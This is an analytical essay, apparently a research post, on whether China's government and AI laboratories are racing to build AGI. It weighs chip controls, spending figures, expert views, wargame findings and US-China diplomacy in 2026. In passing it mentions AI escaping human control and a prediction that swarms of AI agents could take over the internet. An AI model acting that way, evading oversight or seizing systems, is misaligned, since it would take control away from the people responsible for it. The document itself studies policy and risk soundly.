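DeepSeek's ambitions matter because the government seems able to benefit from them, though they would matter more if it had chosen them. Liang told investors that the state "won't give [them] a cent" if the company fails. Yet TMTPost reported that a state-backed chip industry fund was due to be one of the lead investors. Liang also buys Huawei chips, mainly to support the Chinese industry. He said that DeepSeek needed them less than its competitors did because it could get "some noncompliant chips", apparently meaning chips that American rules bar it from buying.

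The state has other ways to influence the laboratories. Baidu had a demonstration version of its chatbot ready in March 2023 but had to wait months for regulators to finish their rules and license it. Political favour can also disappear. ChinaTalk recalled that Premier Li Keqiang praised Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2013, but that the government later targeted the company in its crackdown on technology firms. When Xi Jinping met Liang in early 2025, hardware makers such as Huawei and BYD had the best seats.

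A Chinese company's wish to build AGI is weak evidence that Xi shares it. But it does affect how quickly he could act if he changed his mind, because the government could put more chips and money into laboratories that were already trying. This makes Aschenbrenner's forecast of a sudden Chinese effort more plausible than it would be if only the state could start one.

### Spending and chips

China spends heavily on AI, but far less than America does. The figures in the table come from ChinaTalk's 2025 debate, except those in the last row, which come from *The DeepSeek Thesis* and Brookings.

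| China | United States |
|---|---|
| Alibaba planned to invest $52.4 billion over three years, about $17.5 billion a year | Amazon, Microsoft and Google invested about $206 billion in 2024 |
| The Bank of China planned $140 billion of finance over five years, or $28 billion a year, for the whole AI industry | The Stargate data-centre project intended to spend $100 billion a year |
| Huawei allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek | Technology companies have built clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips |

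The comparisons are rough because some figures are plans and others are actual spending, and the Bank of China's money also covers robots, new materials and drones. Even so, the gap has grown since then. Brookings puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for 2026 at $650 billion. That averages more than $160 billion each, about nine times Alibaba's planned annual investment.

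Low spending can mean that a country doesn't want AGI very much or that it cannot pursue it in the American way. ChinaTalk's Believer argued that China would build huge clusters if export controls did not stop it from getting the chips. The Skeptic replied that China had added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024. That was enough for several clusters of 100,000, but companies and local governments had scattered the chips among many small data centres, and many sat idle. In the Skeptic's view, China's shortage of investors who believed in AGI was greater than its shortage of chips.

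Financial figures also understate what Chinese companies can do. According to Brookings, these companies save computing power by activating only part of a model at a time or by storing its numbers less precisely. DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched GPT-5 on difficult reasoning tasks, probably with far less computing power. Distilling American models may account for some of this success, but Brookings thinks it doesn't account for all of it.

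China's limits on imported chips are its most revealing behaviour. After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited how many of the chips Chinese companies could buy, to protect its own chip industry. That decision makes more sense if Beijing expects a long competition in which relying on American suppliers would be dangerous. A government that expected AGI within two years, and thought the winner would dominate the world, would probably want every good chip it could get.

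Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that China is already sprinting to AGI, and that a government that was not sprinting would be four times as likely to limit chip imports. Learning of the limits should lower that person's estimate to about 10 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and a secret project might have its own supply of chips. But the limits hurt Chinese AI companies, which makes them better evidence of the government's aims than a speech.

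Investors have changed more than the state has. In early 2025, no major Chinese start-up was valued above $3.3 billion, excluding DeepSeek, which had no outside investors. A year later DeepSeek raised about $7 billion, and TMTPost expected the deal to value it at $45 billion. This is the kind of concentration ChinaTalk said to look for, though on a much smaller scale than in the United States. No comparable state project to build AGI is publicly known.

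### Why specialists disagree

Thompson writes that several AI experts used to insist that neither China's government nor its laboratories were devoting large resources to AGI, but that this certainty is weakening. Specialists still draw different conclusions from much the same evidence, partly because they study different groups of people.

Kyle Chan thinks China is running several AI races other than the one to AGI. Brookings describes three, in which Chinese companies are trying to make AI more efficient, get people around the world to use it, and build it into physical products such as phones, cars and robots. They have had success, and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, users have downloaded Chinese models more often than American ones. But a company can run these races and also try to build AGI. Efficient training lets a company do more with scarce chips, and selling AI services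 can pay for research. Brookings accepts that Chinese companies are also rushing to build world-class models.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks many Chinese scientists do want AGI but imagine it differently. Thompson quotes her view that they expect human-level intelligence to need interaction with the physical world. They therefore expect gradual progress, while many Americans expect AI to improve itself rapidly in software. Qian links these beliefs to each country's resources. China is strong in robotics but short of chips, while America has plenty of chips but is weaker in manufacturing.

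If Chinese leaders share this view, they have less reason to fear that an American company will win suddenly. But Liang is an exception. He told investors that world models, which learn to predict how an environment behaves, are "irrelevant" to reaching higher intelligence, and he expects self-improving AI to solve robotics later. Zhipu and Tencent also seem interested in the kind of self-improvement that Qian associates with America. Her account may therefore describe scientists better than it describes the leading laboratories. It also implies that Chinese beliefs could change if chips became plentiful.

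William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET agree that China is taking other routes but are more alarmed by them. In 2022 they were already tracking Chinese work on brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces, and their later work on embodied AI describes a deliberate effort to reach AGI. Some provincial plans include research on brain-inspired AI, which fits this account. ChinaTalk's Skeptic offered a good reason for caution: the history of AI is full of research programmes that would have produced AGI "if only they worked". A government may also fund many kinds of research without expecting any of them to succeed soon.

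Martin Chorzempa calls himself an outlier because he thinks Chinese companies are more committed to AGI and self-improving AI than most people believe. He cites their stated goals and their earnings calls. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports him. It is also consistent with Sheehan's claim that China's political leaders do not judge every development by whether AGI is close, because that claim is not about companies.

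The sharpest disagreement is about the state's aims. Sheehan and Stokes see a government that mainly wants to use AI, while Hannas, Chang and Johnson find evidence in Chinese sources that it takes AGI seriously as a goal. Future budgets could test these views. If the government is serious about AGI, state money for brain-inspired and embodied AI should keep growing even where it produces few useful products. If it mainly wants to use AI, officials should move the money to whatever helps industry.

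Chinese opinion outside government is divided too. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di argues that China's AI industry is developing more resiliently than America's, but he is gloomy about what AI may do to economies and humanity. Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, expects AI to match his own skills within a year. He keeps working because other companies would develop their models without him, and he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI with everyone.

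### China's wider ambitions

How much the United States should fear a Chinese lead in AI depends on what Beijing wants outside AI. "What Does China Want?", a 2025 paper in *International Security* by David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan, argues that China's aims are clear, limited and long-standing. Based on about 12,000 Chinese articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi, it concludes that China is a status quo power that cares most about its regime's stability, its borders and sovereignty, and its economic relations with other countries. On this view, Beijing wants control of Taiwan but does not want to replace the United States as the world's leading power.

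Kang and his co-authors examined how Chinese sources use phrases such as "struggle" and "the East is rising and the West is declining", which Americans often quote as signs of hostility. They found that "struggle", for example, often refers to problems inside China. This is a useful correction to arguments that rely on a few alarming quotations, but critics in the 2026 *Correspondence* say the article's word counts miss Beijing's euphemisms.

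One of the critics, Rush Doshi, had reached almost the opposite conclusion from Party texts in his 2021 book *The Long Game*. He argued that China has followed a strategy to displace the United States, first in Asia and now globally. He compared the Party's writings with China's actions over several decades, and found that both changed when China's leaders changed their view of American power. His method makes it harder to dismiss threatening language as rhetoric, though China's actions often fit more than one explanation. For example, a new naval base could be a step towards global dominance or a way to protect trade.

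China might or might not race to AGI under either view. If Kang and his co-authors are right, China would have little reason to use a lead in AI to conquer distant countries. But a government that cares above all about its own survival and Taiwan might race very hard if it thought American superintelligence would threaten both. If Doshi is right, China would have more to gain from superintelligence, but it might not race if its leaders thought AGI was decades away. The debate is therefore more about how much a Chinese victory would harm the United States than about whether China is trying to win now.

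### The four meanings of "intentions"

Beijing almost certainly wants a strong AI industry, less dependence on American technology, and firm Party control over the industry and the technology. It has said since 2017 that it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. It has not publicly made superintelligence a goal. Nobody outside the leadership can say with confidence whether Beijing would want superintelligence if it thought it could get there first, or how it would use the power.

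The evidence about beliefs has changed the most. In early 2025 it was reasonable to say that Chinese officials showed little sign of taking AGI seriously. By the end of 2026, Party publications were discussing AI that escapes human control. But publications aimed at officials and the public do not reveal when Xi thinks AGI will arrive, or whether he thinks the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. Those two beliefs would affect his decision to race more than a general awareness of danger would.

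China's funding is the easiest of the four to judge. The government mainly supports practical uses of AI, chips and robotics, and the visible spending is far too small for an American-style sprint. A secret project is possible, but a very large one would be hard to reconcile with China's chip shortage and how it uses the chips it has. A state-backed fund's involvement in DeepSeek's fundraising has also made it harder to distinguish funding for industry from funding for AGI.

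Least is known about how Beijing would react to a rival on the verge of superintelligence. Its plans and budgets date from a time when Chinese models were behind American ones and no government had faced that situation. Even Chinese leaders may not know what they would do. Their past reactions to American policy offer some evidence, but export controls and summits are much milder challenges than a rival close to superintelligence.

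## Whether China's aims depend on what the United States does

Beijing's reactions to American policy so far bear on two claims about how its aims could change. The awakening claim is that Beijing will race once it understands what AI can do, whatever Washington does, which would give Washington a reason to get ahead while it can. The provocation claim is that American racing would itself create the Chinese race that Americans fear, which would give Washington a reason not to start. If either claim is true, an accurate account of what Beijing wants today could soon be out of date, which makes China's present aims seem irrelevant.

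### How each claim works

The awakening claim is that progress in AI will itself change Beijing's mind. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness describes what would follow "once the CCP wakes up to AGI". On this account, AI does something that no leader can ignore, Chinese leaders conclude that it will decide which countries are powerful, and they move chips, money and researchers into a national effort. American conduct affects only when this happens. That effect could still be large, because American companies still make most of the breakthroughs that would alarm Beijing, so an American slowdown would probably delay China's reaction too.

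According to the provocation claim, Beijing changes its mind because of what it thinks Americans mean to do with the technology. American officials announce a race, cut off China's access to chips and perhaps start a government project. Chinese leaders conclude that Washington wants permanent dominance, which gives Chinese officials and companies that already favoured a sprint a good argument for one. Americans then take the Chinese sprint as proof that they were right to race.

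A Chinese official looking for signs of such a plan could easily find them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which discusses the ownership, funding and security of a national project, says that superintelligence could give "an unmatched strategic advantage to whoever builds and controls it".

The same event could set off both mechanisms, since a successful American sprint would alarm Beijing about the technology and about Washington at once. The claims have different implications only when one cause is present without the other:

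| | Washington holds back | Washington races |
|---|---|---|
| **AI does not yet look decisive** | No Chinese sprint | A sprint only if provocation is enough |
| **AI looks decisive** | A sprint only if awakening is enough | A sprint if either is enough |

The best test of the awakening claim would be for the United States to visibly hold back while AI kept getting more powerful. If China raced anyway, the claim would be right. The United States has never held back, so nobody has seen how China would respond.

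There is some evidence about the opposite case. Between 2022 and 2025 the United States restricted chip sales, a congressional commission recommended racing to AGI, and the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan. Over the same period Chinese officials showed little sign of taking AGI seriously, and the Chinese state began no visible sprint to build it. Chip controls and hostile language were therefore not enough to cause a sprint, at least within three years, but an American crash programme would be a much stronger provocation.

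The evidence for an awakening is also mixed. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie, and two months later the State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". But the Obama administration had published its own AI strategy in October 2016, so American policy may have mattered too. And the State Council's plan was an industrial policy rather than an attempt to build AGI quickly.

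Aschenbrenner expected that the early automation of software engineering would be among the events that alarmed both governments. That automation is now well under way, and a Party journal has warned of an intelligence explosion, but no large Chinese state project to build AGI is publicly known. This counts somewhat against the awakening claim, though governments can be slow to act. Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, and the US Army did not take charge of building one until 1942.

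*America's Superintelligence Project* also says that the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". If that is right, Beijing's spies would know roughly what American researchers know, so Beijing is probably not holding back out of ignorance. Its leaders would either disbelieve the spies or have decided against a sprint, though the spies' reports might never have reached anyone who could order one.

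### How Chinese analysts read American policy

In Xiao's account, both countries contribute to the AI security dilemma. China's "Made in China 2025" industrial plan, its Belt and Road programme of foreign investment and its spending on high technology made American policymakers fear a challenge to their country's leadership. Washington then widened its definition of national security, put several Chinese companies on a trade blacklist and formed technology alliances that leave China out. Xiao sees no sign that any of this has made the world safer.

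One of Xiao's remedies is for each government to say clearly where cooperation is impossible and then stop expanding those areas. This addresses a weakness in the American approach, because Beijing gains nothing by holding back if it expects the controls to keep growing whatever it does.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that each country wants to stop the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), she said an obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricts China's access to computing power. China's Commerce Ministry has more bluntly accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry".

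Chinese officials who wanted the pressure lifted would call it counterproductive whether or not they believed it. Xiao's account deserves more weight than the ministry's because Xiao concedes that Chinese policies helped to alarm Washington. But even Xiao describes mistrust, which is very different from a decision to build superintelligence. The effect of American policy is easier to see in what China has done about chips.

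### Chip controls, loosened and tightened

China wanted to make its own chips well before the US export controls of October 2022. Made in China 2025, a plan from 2015, aimed to replace foreign components with Chinese ones. The controls made that aim more urgent, because companies that would have preferred Nvidia's chips had to find other suppliers.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that his administration would license sales of Nvidia's H200 and other advanced chips to China. Jake Sullivan told the New York Times that the decision was "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended it, arguing that strict controls might not work and would shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. The defence relied on the view that AI progress had plateaued, but the advances of 2026 have refuted that view.

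Beijing limited purchases of the H200 chip even after the United States loosened its export controls, which suggests that China's chip programme is not simply a reaction to American denial. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chips, though he thought its chipmakers were probably many years behind. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that the Commerce Department had tightened the rules again that Monday, three days before Trump met Xi. The new restrictions cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

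Beijing may have wanted independence from American suppliers all along, or it may have learned from the controls never to rely on those suppliers again. It may also have doubted that the loosening would last, and the November restrictions suggest that this doubt was justified.

If the controls did have a lasting effect, American pressure is easier to apply than to reverse. That would make provocation more dangerous, since a Chinese sprint that began in response to an American one might continue after the Americans stopped. It would also suggest that Beijing might not quickly match American restraint. But China's response to the chip sales reveals little about how it would respond to a real slowdown, because the sales were good business for Nvidia and nobody offered them to Beijing as part of one.

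### What simulation games can show

Researchers can't run this experiment on real governments, but they can have people act it out in a game. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. The teams compete for researchers, computing power and data as they try to develop "radically transformative AI". The paper covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. An independent interviewer asked the three lead facilitators what they had seen, so the findings are patterns they recalled, not counts of outcomes.

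The companies generally raced each other. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. They tended to side with their own governments, and the losing bloc often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Agreements to slow down were possible, but deception was common. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events.

The facilitators found that China, as the players portrayed it, was generally "more consistent and rational" than the United States in trying to reduce risk, partly because American elections disrupted long-term plans. Over the years they became more worried about war, and more accepting of a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They came to think that assuring both democratic and non-democratic governments of their autonomy was critical to a good outcome.

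These games are weak evidence about Beijing. The players were mostly Western, and what they knew about Chinese politics came largely from the same books and newspapers that shape the American debate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Players who struggle with that are unlikely to portray Xi Jinping reliably. The calm and rational China in these games may simply reflect what players expect from a country without competitive elections.

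The games also begin with every team knowing that transformative AI is coming and that the others want it, so Beijing already sees the stakes and the race is already under way. They can't show whether a real Chinese government would reach that point by itself. They are better evidence of what well-informed Westerners would do under pressure, including how readily they would distrust an agreement. That evidence is useful because American fears contribute to the security dilemma as much as Chinese fears do.

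### How much a mistake would cost

If Washington sprints because it believes the awakening claim, but Beijing would have stayed out, Washington causes an unnecessary race. If Washington holds back for fear of provoking Beijing, but Beijing was going to sprint anyway, it gives up part of its lead without preventing a race. The harm from this second mistake depends on the size of the lead.

Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was leading China "by a lot". Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) used benchmark scores to estimate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download), was only about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models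 are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

A lead of only three months weakens the case for sprinting. It is far short of the two years Aschenbrenner wanted for safety, and close to the two months he thought would leave no margin. A sprint might lengthen the lead, but only if Chinese companies could not copy the results. Three American security agencies said in September 2026 that Chinese developers had made "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use distillation.

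But a close follower leaves the leader less time to correct a mistake. Suppose both countries now advance at the same speed, so the gap stays constant. The table shows how long China would take to catch up if their speeds changed.

| What changes | Starting three months behind | Starting six and a half months behind |
|---|---|---|
| The US halves its speed | 6 months | 13 months |
| The US stops | 3 months | 6.5 months |
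| China doubles its speed | 3 months | 6.5 months |
| The US stops and China doubles its speed | 1.5 months | 3.3 months |

If the United States stopped and China carried on, American intelligence would have to notice and American companies restart in less than three months, before China caught up. The United States took more than a decade to get a detailed account of the Soviet biological weapons programme. A halt without inspections would therefore be a serious risk for anyone who thinks coming second would be irreversible. But China would close the gap just as quickly if it doubled its speed, so continuing at full speed wouldn't guarantee the American lead either.

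The table probably makes the danger look greater than it is. Raschka compared publicly available models, and the leading American laboratories have stronger unreleased ones. Benchmarks may also overstate a follower's ability, since matching a known result is easier than finding a new one. A Chinese company that caught up would have less to copy and would still be short of chips, so its progress might slow.

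Many safety policies would reduce the American lead much less than a halt would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of safety measures on the lead is so small that "even the sign is uncertain". If so, Washington can adopt them without deciding whether Beijing is about to start taking the race seriously.

### The September slowdown proposal

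On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for the AI industry to slow down. He predicted that unless researchers agreed to slow down, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. He wrote that pacing AI development worldwide "will require cooperation with China", but warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei also wanted Washington to deny China powerful chips and the machines that make them, act against smugglers, and stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely.

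Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The president did not endorse it, and said the next day that "whoever wins AI, wins". The Global Times, a state-run Chinese newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at containing China. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance.

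China's refusal of Amodei's proposal does little to show whether China is committed to racing or would slow down if the United States did, so it is weak evidence for the awakening claim or anything worse. Amodei combined a slowdown with measures to keep China behind, which gave even a Chinese government willing to match American restraint good reason to reject the package. He also runs a company and could not commit the United States to anything, and the man who could had dismissed the idea.

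Meanwhile, the two governments were holding a dialogue on AI, although Trump was rejecting guardrails in public, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that after Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. They also planned a separate dialogue on AI, which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

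Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, read the emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders. That seems sensible, because Trump's statements have not been consistent. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that just after the summit he compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming and said that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes". He also ruled out working with China on the technology: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

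### "Joint guardrails"

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to create "joint guardrails" for AI. jacquesthibs points out that China's official record of the meeting is short and adds little.

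The one concrete item came from Bessent, who said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement extends an earlier understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent also said that the two countries' competition over AI would not affect the agreement, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

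The agreement could prevent an accident, but we can learn almost nothing from it about whether either government is racing. Even a government that seeks domination wants its generals, not a machine, to decide when to start a war, so it could make and keep this agreement while building superintelligence as fast as possible.

### What would count as a costly signal

Beijing also has to judge American intentions, and the evidence is confusing. In less than a year, Washington loosened its chip controls and then tightened them again. The president dismissed the danger as a hoax in September, then announced joint guardrails in November. The heads of three leading AI companies have backed a slowdown but are still building more powerful models. A cautious Chinese analyst might reasonably plan for the United States to develop AI as fast as it can.

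China's public statements have been more consistent, since Xi and the Party press both say that humans must keep control of AI. But an American analyst could be just as suspicious of China, because Beijing has not announced any limit on how powerful its companies' models may become, and several of those companies are openly working towards AI that improves itself.

A costly signal must be something a government set on winning would refuse to do, but small enough for a frightened government to risk. For the United States, one candidate is a one-month halt to the largest training runs, with some way for Chinese experts to verify it. If China continued at its present speed, the halt would use up about a third of a three-month lead. A government committed to racing would hate to lose that month, but the United States could survive the loss if it were wrong about China. The United States could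 also learn from China's response, because a halt that made no mention of chip controls would be a much fairer test than Amodei's essay.

China is behind, so it has no lead to give up and would have to offer something else. It could let foreign experts see how it uses its largest clusters of chips, which would be hard for a government with a secret project. It could also stop its companies from distilling American models. That would slow those companies down and widen the American lead, and American companies could partly check it from their own usage records, without inspections in China.
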